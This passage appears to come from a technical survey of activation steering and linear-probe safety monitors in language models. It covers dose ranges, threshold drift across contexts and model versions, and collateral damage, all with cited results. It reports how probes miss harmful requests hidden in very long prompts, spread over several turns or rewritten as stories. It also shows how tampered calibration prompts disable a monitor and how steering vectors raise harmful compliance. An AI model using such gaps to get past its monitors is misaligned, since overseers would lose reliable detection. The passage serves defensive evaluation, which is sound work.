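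Suppose the limits are at least 3 nats for dangerous requests, or 95% refused, and at most −2 nats for harmless ones, or 12% refused. If the unsteered log-odds are b₁ for dangerous requests and b₂ for harmless ones, and the slope is g, an acceptable dose m satisfies

(3 − b₁) / g ≤ m ≤ (−2 − b₂) / g

This gives acceptable doses of 2.5 to 3.75 units in chat and 6.7 to 10 units in long conversations. The ranges don't overlap, so no fixed dose is acceptable in both. The team would have to find another vector, limit the intervention to one context, or vary the dose by context.

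### When a variable dose or a clamp would help

Whether another kind of edit solves the problem depends on why the response is weaker in long conversations.

| What changes in long conversations | Coefficient read from the activation | Clamp to a fixed level |
|---|---|---|
| The activation is longer, so RMSNorm shrinks the push | Helps if the coefficient grows with the length | Fails, because RMSNorm shrinks the clamped signal too |
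| The signal starts lower | Helps if the coefficient rises as the signal falls | Helps, but gives every request the same signal |
| Later layers respond less | Helps only if the activation also differs at the edited layer | Fails |
| The direction's effect reverses | Helps only if the coefficient changes sign at the right time | Fails |

If the activation's norm were 2.7 times as large in long conversations as in chat, a vector set to a fixed fraction of that norm would add about 2.5 units in chat and 6.7 in long conversations. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* scales its vectors this way. Over 20 turns, its combined score for expressing the concept and writing fluently stayed at 80%, while other steering methods drifted. The method also filters the vector, so we can't tell from this result how much the scaling contributed.

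The third row is harder to fix because the edited layer may look the same in both contexts, so a coefficient computed there would be the same too. The team could instead set the dose from the conversation's length, but that rule would need testing on other kinds of long conversations.

The team could avoid giving harmless requests a danger signal by clamping only when a monitor detects danger. The monitor would then also have to work in every context.

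### Thresholds on size and on angle

A simple monitor is a linear probe that computes a score w·h from the activation h and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It can miss a concept whose signal has shrunk, even if the concept's direction hasn't changed. The monitor can instead apply a threshold to the cosine of the angle between h and w. The table uses w = (1, 0), a score threshold of 4 and a cosine threshold of 0.5.

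| Change in context | Activation | Score | Cosine | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 8) | 6 | 0.60 | Both |
| Everything halves | (3, 4) | 3 | 0.60 | Cosine only |
| Only the concept's signal halves | (3, 8) | 3 | 0.35 | Neither |
| Only the other signal doubles | (6, 16) | 6 | 0.35 | Score only |

The cosine stays the same when context scales the activation equally in all directions, but it falls when context adds strong signals in other directions. A probe that reads the output of RMSNorm behaves much like a threshold on angle, because RMSNorm has already removed the activation's length. Aparin and Gaintseva's probe results suggest that ignoring length may do little harm. A team can record both numbers in every context and see which varies less.

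### A probe that misses requests in long prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They set the probes' thresholds using short prompts, then hid harmful requests among code from software repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
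|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest token score for each head | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| The same with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The first row follows from arithmetic. If a request takes up a share p of the prompt, the average score is

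p × (request's average) + (1 − p) × (average of the rest)

Suppose a 100-token request has an average score of 4. When it is placed among 900 tokens that average −2, the average over all 1,000 tokens is −1.4. Averaging has applied a gain of 0.1 to the request's score and added a shift of −1.8, even if the request's activations haven't changed.

Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm on longer prompts. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, independently of the others. A 1,000-token prompt then causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt does so 59% of the time. Averaging over ten tokens at a time reduces both dilution and false alarms.

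Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe directly on long prompts. It missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but training it took 22 times as much compute. No probe did well in every context. The ten-token version, which they selected for further tests, had an overall error of 2.6% on a measure that gives most weight to false alarms. But it missed 26% of attacks spread over several conversation turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories.

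### When the ranking survives but the threshold doesn't

Researchers often judge a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it stays the same when context adds the same amount to all scores or multiplies them by the same positive number. But either change can move many prompts across a fixed threshold.

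In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026), the change of context is a new version of the model. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model but kept the probe and threshold. Across 18 tests on 16 pairs of public models, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and at least halved in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in any test.

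If the scores followed a normal curve, that largest rise could come from adding 1.3 standard deviations to every harmless score or from spreading the scores about 2.3 times as widely around the same mean. Shire and Kim needed both the mean and the spread of the new scores to predict the change in false alarms. Together, these predicted the change within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 comparisons, but in only 77% of the 22 where the rate had moved substantially.

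The simplest repair is to run stored harmless prompts through the new model and set the threshold again. In the nine tests where they reported this, it brought false alarms back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. Whether it also restores detection depends on what shrank. Suppose harmless prompts average 0 and harmful ones 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts and 95% of harmful ones. Two changes are possible:

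- **All scores halve.** The old threshold catches only 26% of harmful prompts. Harmless scores have also moved closer to zero, so setting the threshold again lowers it to 1.16 and restores detection to 95%.
- **Only the average of the harmful scores halves.** Detection falls to 37%. The harmless scores are the same as before, so the threshold stays at 2.33 and the repair does nothing.

Shire and Kim report that Varshney found a similar difference in constructed scores. Refitting the threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to a shift, but less than half of the accuracy lost to a weaker signal. An approver therefore needs harmful test prompts as well as harmless ones. The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful requests.

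Changing the users can have as large an effect as changing the model. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set jailbreak detectors to flag 5% of prompts from a curated set of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, one detector flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on the model. Setting the threshold on real traffic reduced false alarms but revealed that the detectors mostly missed some kinds of attack, despite a high AUROC. They recommend reporting the detection rate for each kind of attack at a fixed low rate of false alarms, which for a monitor is equivalent to reporting the worst context.

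Thresholds that switch an edit on and off have the same problem. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), 10% of positions in ordinary text exceeded the threshold, compared with 3.8% in answers with many numbers and 12.7% in chat instructions. An edit that switched on above that threshold would act more than three times as often in the chat instructions as in the answers with many numbers. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) concludes that a threshold tuned on one style of medical writing doesn't transfer to another, even where AUROC does.

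Refitting a probe's threshold on a few examples from a new context can recover most of the lost accuracy and still leave the probe little more accurate than a constant prediction. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. With the probe's direction fixed, refitting the threshold on eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of the accuracy gap between the old threshold and the best possible one. However, only 13% to 29% of the examples were positive, and even the best threshold was less than 3 percentage points more accurate than always predicting "not ready". Most of the recovered accuracy could therefore have come from predicting "not ready" more often.

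### Side effects at the dose a context needs

Raising the dose to suit a resistant context also increases what the edit does to everything else. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define collateral damage as the average squared change along directions other than the intended one. They estimate it as

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Here h is the original activation, x is the edited one, and Σ is the average of hhᵀ over a sample of text. The estimated damage is larger for changes along directions where ordinary activations are large. If the edit adds m units of a vector v and nothing rescales the result, x − h is mv and the damage is m² vᵀΣv, so it grows with the square of m. Going from 2.5 to 6.7 units in the earlier example would multiply it by about 7. At any fixed m, the estimated damage would be the same in long conversations as in chat,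 but the benefit would be less than half as large.

In Qwen2.5 14B, this measure had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. This is partly expected, because the comparison included many steering strengths, and stronger steering tends to increase the damage and lower accuracy. The drop in performance itself is more informative. In Gemma 2 9B, adding a vector strong enough to make the model comply with 30% to 40% of harmful requests lowered benchmark performance by 10% to 20%.

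Nguyen and colleagues also developed an edit that moves the activation to a chosen angle without changing its length, while minimizing the damage. At the same rate of harmful compliance, it was up to 20% more accurate than plain addition. But simply rotating the activation to the chosen angle did almost as well, with average accuracy within about 0.3 points on all four models. Most of the improvement over addition therefore seems to come from controlling length and angle rather than from the weighting by Σ.

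Benchmarks of general ability can miss changes in how readily a model gives harmful answers. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code and took the average difference in activations between the fine-tuned and original models. They added this vector to the original models' activations and gave the models harmful requests, most of which were unrelated to code. The table shows the percentage of answers that were both harmful and coherent on StrongREJECT, one of the two sets of requests.

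| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

In all six models, steering did more harm than the fine-tuning that produced the vector. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause comparable increases in harm, so the vector's content matters, not just the disturbance from adding it. These results don't show that a refusal vector would have the same effect, but Cao and colleagues cite work by Xiong and others in which vectors with harmless purposes, such as making a model answer in JSON, made jailbreaks more successful.

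In a separate series of tests on Qwen3.5 27B, the rate of harmful answers was 0.3% at a strength of 1, 37.4% at 2.5, 12.8% at 3 and zero at 5. This series had its own settings, which may be why its rate at a strength of 3 was lower than the one in the table. At a strength of 5, only 4 of the model's 313 answers were coherent enough to count, so the zero didn't mean that the model had become safe again. A team that tested only strengths of 1 and 5 would have seen almost no harmful answers. If another context made the model 2.5 times as responsive, a strength of 1 there could act like 2.5 here. The harmful requests therefore belong in every context and at every dose of the protocol, with coherence scored separately.
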